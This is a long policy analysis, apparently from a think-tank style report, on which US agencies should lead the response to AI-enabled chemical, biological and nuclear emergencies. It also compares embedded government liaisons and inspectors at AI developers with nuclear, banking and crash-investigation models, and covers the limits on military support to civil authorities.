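The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work, such as building the tests, and with what resources. The formal assignments also did not reliably indicate which agencies would act. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, says the Commerce Department used export controls within weeks to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. This was apparently the Anthropic case of 12 June. The order had given Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST. The Treasury, which has major tasks under the order, had done very little on AI policy six months earlier.

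### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangers that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results. The law firm's list of dangers does not include nuclear or radiological threats.

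If the auditor found that a biology safeguard had failed, it would report the failure to the company's board. The accord, as Crowell & Moring describe it, includes no commitment to tell the government. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These measures are useful for preventing an emergency, but they don't specify who would respond to one.

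Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the Force reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, but the announcement did not specify any powers.

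Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown. According to Stan, Clayton also took on a working group on the accord, while Michael took on the reporting system for developers.

The risk report that the Force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology could recommend who should respond, but Gold describes no requirement that it do so. Horizon's guide, written in June, lists the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as members of the council, and Huang later signed the accord for Nvidia. If both are still members, people with a large financial stake in AI will help judge how dangerous it is.

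The Force could still name a lead. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) says its remit reportedly includes how Washington should respond to AI incidents. But none of its four leaders has worked in medicine, biology or emergency management, judging by the careers described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton was a prosecutor and financial regulator, Ferguson is a lawyer, and Michael and Kupor came from technology companies and venture capital. The Force could coordinate a response without that background if the right people were involved, but the lack of it would be more serious if the Force tried to direct one.

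### The candidates

Six offices could plausibly lead. The table compares them on what a lead office would need to respond to an emergency at any hour, and on the interests that might distort its judgement.

| Candidate | Expertise | Power in an emergency | Security clearances | Staff on duty at night | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testing AI models | None over developers or responders | Some staff | No public duty desk | Needs developers' goodwill to get access |
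| Intelligence director's office (ODNI) | Foreign threats | Coordinates intelligence agencies; can't search, arrest or treat anyone | Nearly all staff | Yes | Its head also chairs a task force that promotes US leadership in AI |
| FBI | Investigation and CBRN threats | Search and arrest, within the law | Nearly all staff | Yes | May later investigate the developer |
| Homeland Security | Disasters (FEMA) and software security (CISA) | Coordinates the federal response | Many staff | Yes | Few obvious ones |
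| Commerce office in the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | AI regulation, if it can recruit | Could block a dangerous model | Undecided | Undecided | Would regulate the companies whose reports it needs |
| White House coordinator | Depends on the person | Can summon every department | Yes | Yes | Also answers for the President's political and economic aims |

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the government's "interagency lead for AI risks". In this role, CAISI would be the central source of technical knowledge about AI but would not command other agencies. Its knowledge would "complement, rather than replace" what they know about their own subjects.

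Egan and colleagues give the other tasks to other bodies. A standing working group, modeled on the Cyber Response Group, would handle policy under the White House science office and the National Security Council. It would write playbooks in advance, setting out which legal powers apply to each AI risk and who must be told. After an incident, a review board with the power to demand documents would work out what had gone wrong. Their proposal is therefore compatible with HHS leading the response to an outbreak while the FBI investigates who started it.

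Even the modest version would stretch CAISI's small budget, which Egan and colleagues want to raise to $59.2 million a year. They also note that the highest salary for an AI evaluation post in NIST's budget request for 2025 was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team. Someone who can earn twice as much testing models elsewhere is unlikely to take a government job that also requires being on call at night.

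CAISI's lack of enforcement power is partly an advantage. Developers give it access voluntarily, and they can speak fairly freely to an office that can't fine them. Egan and colleagues report that one frontier developer received legal advice not to work with the government on CBRN assessments at all, because of the possible liability. Developers would be even more cautious with a lead that had enforcement powers. But an office that needs a developer's permission to test its models may hesitate to tell the White House that the developer's safeguards are broken.

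By contrast, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. The power to block models would help in Case 2 if a developer refused to fix its safeguard. It would not help the patients in Case 3, and it might make developers slower to call the government. The bill is not law, and even if Congress passed it soon, the new regulator would need time to recruit staff.

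ODNI can combine a developer's warning with foreign intelligence better than any other candidate. If the user in Case 1 turned out to be working for a hostile state, the agencies ODNI oversees might already have the missing information. But ODNI can't act inside the United States on what it learns.

The FBI can act, and it has the strongest claim to lead once there is a suspect. But the AI task force at the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, may ask prosecutors and other Justice offices to notify it before they open an AI-related investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review. This could stop two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same user. It could also delay a case, but an urgent investigation would probably not have to wait, because the department's memorandum provides for notification only on request.

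Homeland Security is the most conventional choice. It already coordinates large federal responses and has operations centres that run around the clock. But its expertise is in disasters (FEMA) and software (CISA), and neither agency specialises in what someone could learn about a pathogen from a language model. CISA has also lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon.

A White House coordinator could start immediately, without a new law, and could make a reluctant department cooperate, but would have no laboratory or agents. The current White House also has a stated aim that could conflict with the safest response to misuse. Trump's announcement gave the Force the purpose of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". If the safest response to a jailbreak were to switch off the leading American model for a week, a coordinator would have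 to recommend that to a President who regards the model as a national asset. Presidents weigh competing interests in any emergency, but this conflict is a reason for someone outside the White House to make the technical judgement first and write it down.

REACT, the council of outside experts that Rosen and Covino propose, could supply that judgement. It would advise rather than lead, so it would not compete with any of the six. Its members might not be independent, however, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a frontier developer, used to work for one or may want to. Engineers from one company could end up assessing a disaster involving a rival's system. Requiring members to declare their interests in advance and stand aside where necessary would deal with the worst conflicts. Drawing some members from universities and the national laboratories would also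 help.

REACT's severity threshold would also need a common scale for AI incidents, which the government doesn't have. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set their own severity scores and leave a shared approach for future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same jailbreak differently.

In a national security memorandum of 5 June, the administration told the Office of Personnel Management to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside specialists the government can call on, according to Horizon. A council and a reserve would be good at different things. In Case 2, a panel of rival engineers could try the jailbreak on their own models and report by morning which ones it broke. The health department in Case 3 instead needs one person in the building who can ring the developer, understand the answer and tell a doctor how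 far to trust it.

### Does AI need a lead of its own?

The main dispute is whether a separate AI lead should run the response or whether the hazard's usual lead should, with support from AI specialists. Most published proposals fall between these positions, but the two extremes are easier to test.

The argument for an AI lead has three premises:

1. Responders can't handle an AI-enabled threat well unless they understand the model.
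2. None of the agencies that usually lead understands frontier models.
3. Borrowing specialists isn't enough, so whoever understands the model should be in charge.

The first premise is true of Case 2, where the whole problem is how the model behaves. It is partly true of Case 4, because an engineer could tell investigators what a model with its safeguards removed could explain. It is mostly false of Case 3, because the doctors need only the toxin's name and can use that without knowing how the model works.

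The second premise is fair to HHS and FEMA but too sweeping about the government as a whole. Horizon notes that the Energy Department's national laboratories were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings, and that its three nuclear weapons laboratories have deep CBRN expertise. They may have the best combination of AI and CBRN knowledge in government, but they would not run the response to an outbreak or a criminal investigation. AI agencies, in turn, lack CBRN knowledge. According to Egan and colleagues, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said in 2025 that departments such as Energy could supply the subject experts for CBRN tests of AI models. An AI agency put in charge of a poisoning would have to borrow as much knowledge as a health agency does now.

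The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and existing practice is evidence against it. When the FBI evaluates a threat, it consults weapons specialists from other agencies without handing them the investigation. Some feature of AI, such as how quickly the models change, may make outside advice unusually hard to use, but that is a better reason to find better advisers than to put someone else in charge.

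An AI lead would also need a rule for when to take over, and AI use is a poor trigger. Egan and colleagues observe that it may often be unclear whether AI played any part in a biological or other security incident. Investigators might not find out until days later, or they might find an AI app on a suspect's phone that had nothing to do with the plot. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 suspects have used a chatbot and that it mattered in five cases. A rule that changed the lead whenever AI use was discovered would change it 60 times, including 55 times when the chatbot had not mattered. In Case 3, the change would come at about hour 7, when the health department and the FBI had just begun working together.

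The argument for keeping the usual lead has three premises as well:

1. An outbreak or a chemical release needs much the same response whatever caused it.
2. Legal powers and trained staff are organised by hazard.
3. AI specialists will be available when the lead needs them.

Most of the response is the same whether or not an AI system was involved. Nurses isolate patients and laboratories run tests in the same way whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course. An AI system's involvement matters more for judging what might happen next. If a jailbreak is circulating, a poisoning in one city may be the first of several by people who have never met, and a health department that treats it as a local crime won't warn other cities. Existing plans also take the cause into account, since suspected intent brings in the FBI and can change which agency leads the response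 to a radiation incident.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since the laws on searches and quarantine already give those powers to particular officials.

The third premise is false at present, because no federal plan requires CAISI, the NSA or a national laboratory to send an AI specialist to a health department. Somebody would have to employ these specialists, get them security clearances and put them on call, so providing AI support is harder than people who favour the usual lead sometimes assume.

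Choosing the lead agency by hazard also relies on an unstated assumption that some hazard has appeared. In Case 2 nobody is ill and nothing has leaked, so there is no lead agency to support. If the government waits until the jailbreak hurts someone, it loses the days in which it could most easily have prevented the harm.

In a recent cyber case, the agencies that normally deal with the hazard took the lead in public, although AI had discovered it and a new AI task force was available. When AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued the public warning, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. CNA reported that members of the Super Intelligence Force then repeated the government's assessment when they met the companies. This is only one case, and an easy one, because the NSA and CISA already have AI specialists, while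 HHS would start with much less AI expertise. Horizon still expects the offices that have historically handled biological incidents to play a larger part if AI has a comparable effect on biology.

The usual lead agency therefore has the stronger claim to lead whenever there is a patient, a suspect or a contaminated site. An AI body should lead on the model itself, which means confirming the flaw, checking the developer's repair and warning other developers. That work would be the whole response in Case 2 and one part of it in Case 3, alongside the medical response and the investigation, much as asset response is one part of the response under the cyber directive. CAISI is the natural choice, but it would first need a duty officer, a few specialists on call and a standing instruction to send them when HHS or the FBI asks.

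Agencies could agree beforehand on when the lead changes. If a suspect emerged in Case 2, the FBI would take over the investigation while CAISI continued its work on the model. If someone fell ill, the health department would lead on treatment. The agencies would need a White House coordinator only when two of them disagreed, for example over whether to take the model offline before the FBI had traced its users.

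This arrangement would look worse if one flaw in a model helped many attackers. Fixing or withdrawing the model might then save more people than anything a single health department could do, and the official in charge of the model would have a much stronger claim to lead the whole response. No such case has occurred with a CBRN threat, and the argument for putting that official in the lead depends a good deal on how likely one is.

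### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain settles most of these questions in advance through its *lead government department* rule. The government assigns each type of emergency to a department, which plans for it and coordinates the national response. The Home Office leads on terrorism and the Department of Health and Social Care on infectious disease. When it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office decides. In the most serious emergencies, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, and a scientific advisory group called SAGE can advise them. Like REACT, SAGE brings in outside experts and leaves the decisions to ministers.

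The AI Security Institute would supply this system with specialists. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests frontier models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, but Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than anything in the American framework. Egan and colleagues put its funding for 2026 at about $88 million, much more than CAISI's. Britain is therefore close to having the body that usually handles a hazard lead the response, with AI specialists in support. Case 2 is less clear, because a jailbreak with no victim is neither terrorism nor disease. The science department would presumably take it, with the Institute doing most of the work, but the Institute is a research body and can't order a developer to fix anything.

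When China's Communist Party and State Council revised the national emergency plan in 2025, they included AI security among the risks it covers, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. American planners have not done the equivalent. This gives Chinese officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't create an AI lead for a CBRN attack. Chinese emergency management sorts events into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents (a category that includes terrorism), and different authorities handle each, so an outbreak would still be a public health incident even if a chatbot had helped to cause it.

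The larger difference between China and the United States is above the ministries, where Party leaders can instruct the health authorities, the police, the internet regulator and, in practice, the developer. China could therefore come closer to unity of command. Faster orders would help only if the leaders giving them had accurate information.

The European Union has the most powerful AI-specific body of the three but is the least able to run an emergency response. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 100 experts by late 2025, according to Egan and colleagues. It supervises the most capable general-purpose models and receives reports of serious incidents under binding law, so in Case 2 it could press a developer in ways that CAISI and the British institute can't. But policing, medical care and national security are mainly the responsibility of the 27 member states. The Commission's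 Emergency Response Coordination Centre works around the clock, but its main job is to arrange help between countries rather than command their responders.

If Case 3 happened in Rotterdam, Dutch health authorities and police would lead. The AI Office might learn of the developer's role from an incident report, but the code of practice could give the developer days to send one. Doctors would need the name of the toxin long before then, so someone in the Netherlands would still have to know whom to call at the developer.

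## Government staff stationed inside AI companies

Police and doctors could more easily reach the right person at a developer if a government official already worked there. Several proposals since 2024 would put outsiders inside AI companies, under names such as embedded auditors, evaluators and resident inspectors. These proposals often combine jobs that other industries give to different people.

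A *resident inspector* works at a company full time and checks whether it follows the rules. An *on-site liaison* is a government official stationed at a company to pass information and requests between it and the government. An *incident investigator* arrives after something has gone wrong and works out why.

| Role | Access it needs | Whom it serves | Powers it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | Nearly everything an employee can see, without asking first | The regulator | To record violations, which the regulator can then punish |
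| On-site liaison | Safety and security staff at any hour, test results and jailbreak reports | The home agency, while keeping the company's confidences | None over the company, but a right to reach senior officials quickly |
| Incident investigator | All records and staff relevant to the incident | A body that neither regulates nor promotes the industry | To demand documents and testimony, but not to punish |

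One person would struggle to serve as liaison, inspector and investigator. An engineer who finds a broken safeguard will probably speak more freely to a liaison than to someone who can start a penalty case. An investigator may have to ask why the inspector missed a problem, which would be awkward if one person held both roles. The liaison should also be unable to browse users' conversations, because a court might treat any browsing as a warrantless government search.

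### Resident inspectors at nuclear power stations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at American nuclear power stations in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has long kept at least two inspectors at each operating site and normally reassigns them within seven years. Once they have passed the same identity, security and radiation checks as regular employees, federal rules give them "unfettered access" equal to an employee's. The operator must provide them with an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

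On an ordinary day, resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) walk through the nuclear plant, watch the control room and check a sample of the safety equipment and maintenance records. If the operator declares an emergency, it must notify the NRC within an hour. A resident inspector goes to the control room or the station's emergency centre and tells the NRC's 24-hour operations centre what is happening. The inspector doesn't run the reactor or give orders to its operators. When a larger NRC team arrives, the inspector briefs it.

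In those first hours, the inspector does much of a liaison's job. This works because the hazard is in the building and the inspector can phone experts at the NRC. An inspector at an AI company could watch engineers repair a safeguard but couldn't see where a user might be making a weapon or where victims were being treated. CAISI also has no public duty desk for the inspector to call.

### Examiners at the largest banks

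The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banks. These teams can be much bigger than those at nuclear stations. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Examiners read internal reports, question risk managers and can press the bank to correct weaknesses long before outsiders learn of them.

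A bank can give a government examiner a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else, and an examiner who discloses confidential information can face prosecution. AI developers would have good reason to want the same protections. A government specialist would most want to read documents like a company lawyer's candid memo about a failed biology safeguard, and a victim's family would want the same memo for a lawsuit.

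Bank examiners are a less useful model for emergencies than nuclear inspectors. They mostly work on slow problems such as bad loans and weak controls, and they have no equivalent of a control room to go to in an emergency.

### Crash investigators and the party system

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team under an investigator-in-charge. The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and can't keep an expert on every engine and aircraft, so it borrows experts through its *party system*. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions can contribute technical specialists, who work in groups led by NTSB staff. The Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. Lawyers, insurers and people seeking damages are excluded.

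The parties to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation help gather the facts and may submit their own conclusions, but the board alone decides the probable cause. Courts can't admit the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for a manufacturer to be frank. The board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for releasing information early, although Tesla said that it had withdrawn.

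An obvious weakness of the system is that the manufacturer's experts work for a company that may have to pay damages. Researchers at RAND warned the NTSB about this conflict of interest around 2000. An investigation of an AI model would have the same weakness, but it would probably also need the developer's experts, because few people outside the company can explain why a safeguard failed.

The NTSB also gives up its priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime. The FBI then leads, with NTSB support. That rule would suit CBRN cases well. In Case 3, where someone has poisoned eleven people, the FBI would have first claim on the developer's records. In Case 2, where a jailbreak has hurt nobody, a safety investigator could lead from the start. The review board that Egan and colleagues propose could carry out such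 safety investigations.

### What the proposals would create

Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government place auditors in AI companies whose systems affect national security. The auditors, modeled on nuclear resident inspectors, would have privileged access to security-relevant information. They also mention embedding intelligence agency staff to help stop foreign states from stealing model weights. This version therefore already combines two jobs, checking the company and protecting it, but the recommendation adds no emergency duties.

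The idea won much wider support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, each frontier company would give a permanent team of evaluators the same access as an employee, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators, who would come from independent organisations rather than the government, would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models.

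By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation, and Anthropic had begun working with some voluntarily. The principle still concerns independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first assessments concern whether models behave as intended during training and inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets similar priorities: how developers monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models share their developers' aims. Neither list includes biology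 jailbreaks by outside users.

Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to addressing CBRN misuse. It would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to tell the department about an imminent risk of mass harm within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The listed risks include the creation or release of a biological weapon, but the article mentions no chemical or nuclear equivalent. The timing is also poorly suited to an emergency. Because assessments would be periodic, an evaluator who heard about a jailbreak between them might have no deadline for reporting it.

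The SAFE AI Act discussion draft is the main current proposal for placing government staff inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would embed government evaluators in the companies to test models before internal use or release. Two rival bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent organisations instead. The SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes incident reporting and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, but does not mention embedded staff.

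The Commerce Secretary would get that emergency power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. For a time, the Secretary might therefore be able to halt a model without an evaluator on site to explain what was wrong with it.

According to public descriptions, these evaluators would test models and report their findings. None has a stated role during a CBRN emergency, such as finding the right engineer for the FBI or warning CAISI about a jailbreak at night. Congress could add such a role to the SAFE AI Act fairly easily, but asking the same evaluator to test a company's models and be its trusted contact would recreate the conflict between inspector and liaison.

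### Capture by the company or the White House

*Regulatory capture* happens when officials come to serve the interests of the industry they oversee. It can happen without bribery. An official who eats lunch with the same engineers every day may start to share their view of what is reasonable, and may hope to join them at a much higher salary.

The best-known evidence on whether resident staff are captured by the companies they oversee comes from banking. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, and one employee claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings of colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank.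 The New York Fed denied her claim that it had fired her over her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit. These accounts suggest capture is a real danger for resident staff, but they don't show how often it happens or whether visiting examiners would have done better.

Private evaluators also have a financial reason to be agreeable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that AI companies choose the outsiders who assess their safety claims. Anthropic's bill would let companies pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator would still want the company's business next year. Government staff would not have this problem because the government pays their salaries.

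Government staff face a different pressure, from the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's director in April partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. A company in a dispute with the administration might well suspect that a liaison was there to gather information to use against it. Anthropic would have particular reason to, since CNA reports that the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February.

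Capture can also favour large companies over small ones. In a September paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulatory moat is a rule that established firms can afford to follow but newcomers can't. Two resident officials would be a much greater burden on a start-up with thirty employees than on Google. Small developers could share a liaison who visited regularly and was otherwise available by phone.

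### Finding enough people

Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Transformer reports that the British AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

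The number of people needed depends heavily on the job. Six companies signed the White House accord in September. A week has 168 hours, so someone working 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of it. After holidays and illness, keeping one desk occupied day and night takes about five people:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2, or about 5 with leave

6 companies × 5 people = 30

Placing two liaisons at each company, taking turns to be on call, would require only 12 people in total. A liaison would need to understand CBRN threats, follow an engineer's explanation and know whom to call in government, but wouldn't have to be a leading AI researcher. The shortage of qualified people is much worse for inspectors, who have to recognise when a company's own experts are wrong.

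Hersman suggests finding staff through temporary postings, liaison assignments, a reserve of specialists modelled partly on the National Guard, and exchanges with departments such as Defense. Companies could share the cost. Someone on a temporary posting from an AI company shouldn't serve as a liaison at that company or at one of its competitors.

### Trade secrets and hidden problems

Developers have spent billions of dollars on training methods that a competitor could copy from a few documents. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are letting outside evaluators in but have stopped short of full employee-like access, largely to protect intellectual property. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.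 Apollo also can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

Those terms might be tolerable for a report that the public reads months later, but in an emergency a liaison must be able to pass on an engineer's warning before the company's lawyers have confirmed it. The liaison could do this without learning how the company trains its models, because CAISI or the FBI needs to know only what a jailbreak does and who may have used it. An inspector needs to see more, and so would need stronger legal duties of secrecy, like those on bank examiners.

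Companies can also hide problems from government staff who work on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. The operator later admitted that employees had misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made through its London office, even though the OCC had 65 examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important figures out of its regular reports and that the OCC had failed to follow up.

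Some gaps in AI reporting have causes other than concealment. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. A government official stationed at the company might have heard about the incident from staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about testing, arguing that it is hard to judge from outside whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

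But an official's presence can also change what people write down. If engineers believe that anything in a shared document may reach a regulator, some will discuss bad news by phone. Nuclear and banking inspectors have legal powers to demand records and have still missed serious problems, so a liaison without those powers would be unlikely to catch a company determined to hide something. To catch such a company, the government needs inspectors and protection for employees who speak up.

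### Rotation, clearances and reporting lines

Rotation limits how close an official can get to the host company, but each departure loses knowledge of who does what there. The NRC's seven-year limit suits reactors, which change slowly, but with a new AI model every couple of months, a liaison might see a dozen in two years. If each company had two liaisons serving two-year terms that started a year apart, one of them would always have at least a year's experience there. Barring liaisons from joining the host company for a year afterwards would also limit how close they get to it, and senior bank examiners already face such a rule.

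A security clearance lets the liaison hear what intelligence agencies know about a user or a jailbreak. It doesn't make the liaison independent or allow them to share secrets with engineers who lack clearances. The company therefore needs a few cleared employees of its own and access to a secure room. Otherwise the liaison might know that a hostile laboratory was asking about a particular toxin but be unable to tell the people who could block the questions.

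Company staff can speak more candidly to a government liaison who reports separately from inspectors and investigators. The liaison would report to the single point of contact, an inspector to the regulator and an investigator to an independent board. Each agency would set its own officials' pay and promotions without consulting the host company. The liaison's everyday notes would stay out of enforcement files unless life was in danger, and this exception would be published so that engineers knew in advance what the liaison had to pass on. Separate reporting lines would offer little protection if the point of contact and the regulator both answered to the same White House aide.

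GovAI recommends clear escalation mechanisms, meaning agreed routes for taking an urgent concern to someone with more authority. A liaison needs one route inside the company, to an executive who can restrict a model even at night, and another inside the government.

### Case 2 with and without a liaison

The table compares two versions of the first 24 hours of Case 2, the biology jailbreak reported on a Friday evening, using invented details. The government has no night-time contact office in either version, but in the second it has stationed liaisons at the main developers and put a few specialists on call.

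| Time | Without a liaison | With a liaison |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | The report reaches the developer | The report reaches the developer |
| 20:00 | Engineers confirm that the jailbreak works and start on a repair | Engineers do the same, and one rings the liaison |
| 22:00 | After some debate, a manager emails CAISI's general inbox | The liaison has reached a CAISI tester and a cleared biologist, who reads the model's answers |
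| Midnight | Engineers guess which subjects to protect first | The biologist names the most worrying subject, and the developer blocks it for the weekend |
| Saturday, 06:00 | The first repair goes live and passes the developer's own tests | The first repair goes live, and CAISI finds a rewording that still works |
| 12:00 | Managers discuss whether to tell competitors | Liaisons at other developers have arranged tests, and one more model fails |
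| 18:00 | The developer thinks it has fixed the flaw, and nobody at CAISI has read the email | Engineers have blocked the rewording, and the second company is repairing its model |

With a liaison, the developer knows better which answers are dangerous, a second team tests the repair, and the other company gets a warning. The first repair is no faster, because only the developer's engineers can write it. Blocking a whole subject also means that legitimate researchers lose the model's help for a weekend. The developer would search its own records for earlier uses of the jailbreak and decide whether to refer anyone to the FBI, so that the liaison never handled users' names.

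A good contact office staffed at night could provide most of this without stationing anyone at the company. The liaison's advantage is familiarity. The engineer doesn't have to prove their identity, and the liaison knows which members of the safety team tend to exaggerate. But if no specialists were on call, the liaison would be leaving them messages on Friday night, and the right-hand column would look much like the left.

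After a jailbreak dispute took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June, Hersman blamed the improvised response partly on a lack of shared facts. A liaison who had watched Anthropic's engineers test the jailbreak might have provided those facts. But CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, describing a struggle among people with access to the President. Besides being stationed at the company, a liaison would therefore need a guaranteed hearing from the officials who decide what happens to a model.

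## Where civilian authority ends and military authority begins

Inside the United States, civilian agencies lead the response to a chemical attack and the armed forces help when asked, an arrangement called *defence support of civil authorities*. This is so even though the armed forces own much of the best equipment for dealing with an unknown poison. According to the National Academies, the US Army commonly uses detectors that recognise chemical weapons almost at once, while local fire crews are unlikely to have such devices or the money and staff to run them.

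An attack prepared with AI creates problems for this arrangement that its designers did not plan for. Some of the evidence is on a company's servers, where the military's decontamination skills are of no use. The attacker may work for a foreign state, and the Defense Department may depend on the same AI model that helped the attacker.

### Asking for military help

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010), a directive last amended in 2018. It still appears in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the department's policies. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, but the statutes keep the old name.)

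A civilian agency normally requests military help in writing and promises to repay the cost. Defense officials then consider whether the help would be legal, whether anyone might use lethal force, how much danger the troops would face, what it would cost, whether the job suits the department, and whether it would leave the forces less ready for other missions. Lower-ranking officials can approve some kinds of help, but for a CBRN incident the decision generally belongs to the Secretary of Defense. Federal troops stay under military command throughout, so FEMA can ask them to set up a decontamination line outside a hospital but can't give them orders.

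When lives are in danger and there is no time to ask the Secretary, a local commander can act without approval under *immediate response authority*. The commander of a nearby base could send a decontamination team after one telephone call from a fire chief, with the paperwork to follow. The commander must report the decision up the chain of command at once and review the need for help within 72 hours, but the help can continue after that if the emergency does. The troops can't compel civilians to do anything, so they could wash and treat people but not keep them inside a quarantined building.

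### What troops may not do

The best-known limit is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 (18 U.S.C. § 1385), named for the group of people a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. It originally covered the Army. Congress added the Air Force in the 1950s, and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021.

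According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, courts have found that military help to police violates the Act when police make "direct active use" of military investigators, when the military's part "pervades the activities" of the police, or when troops exercise compulsory power over citizens. The armed forces do not violate the Act when they act for a military purpose, an exception that could matter if a foreign state is involved.

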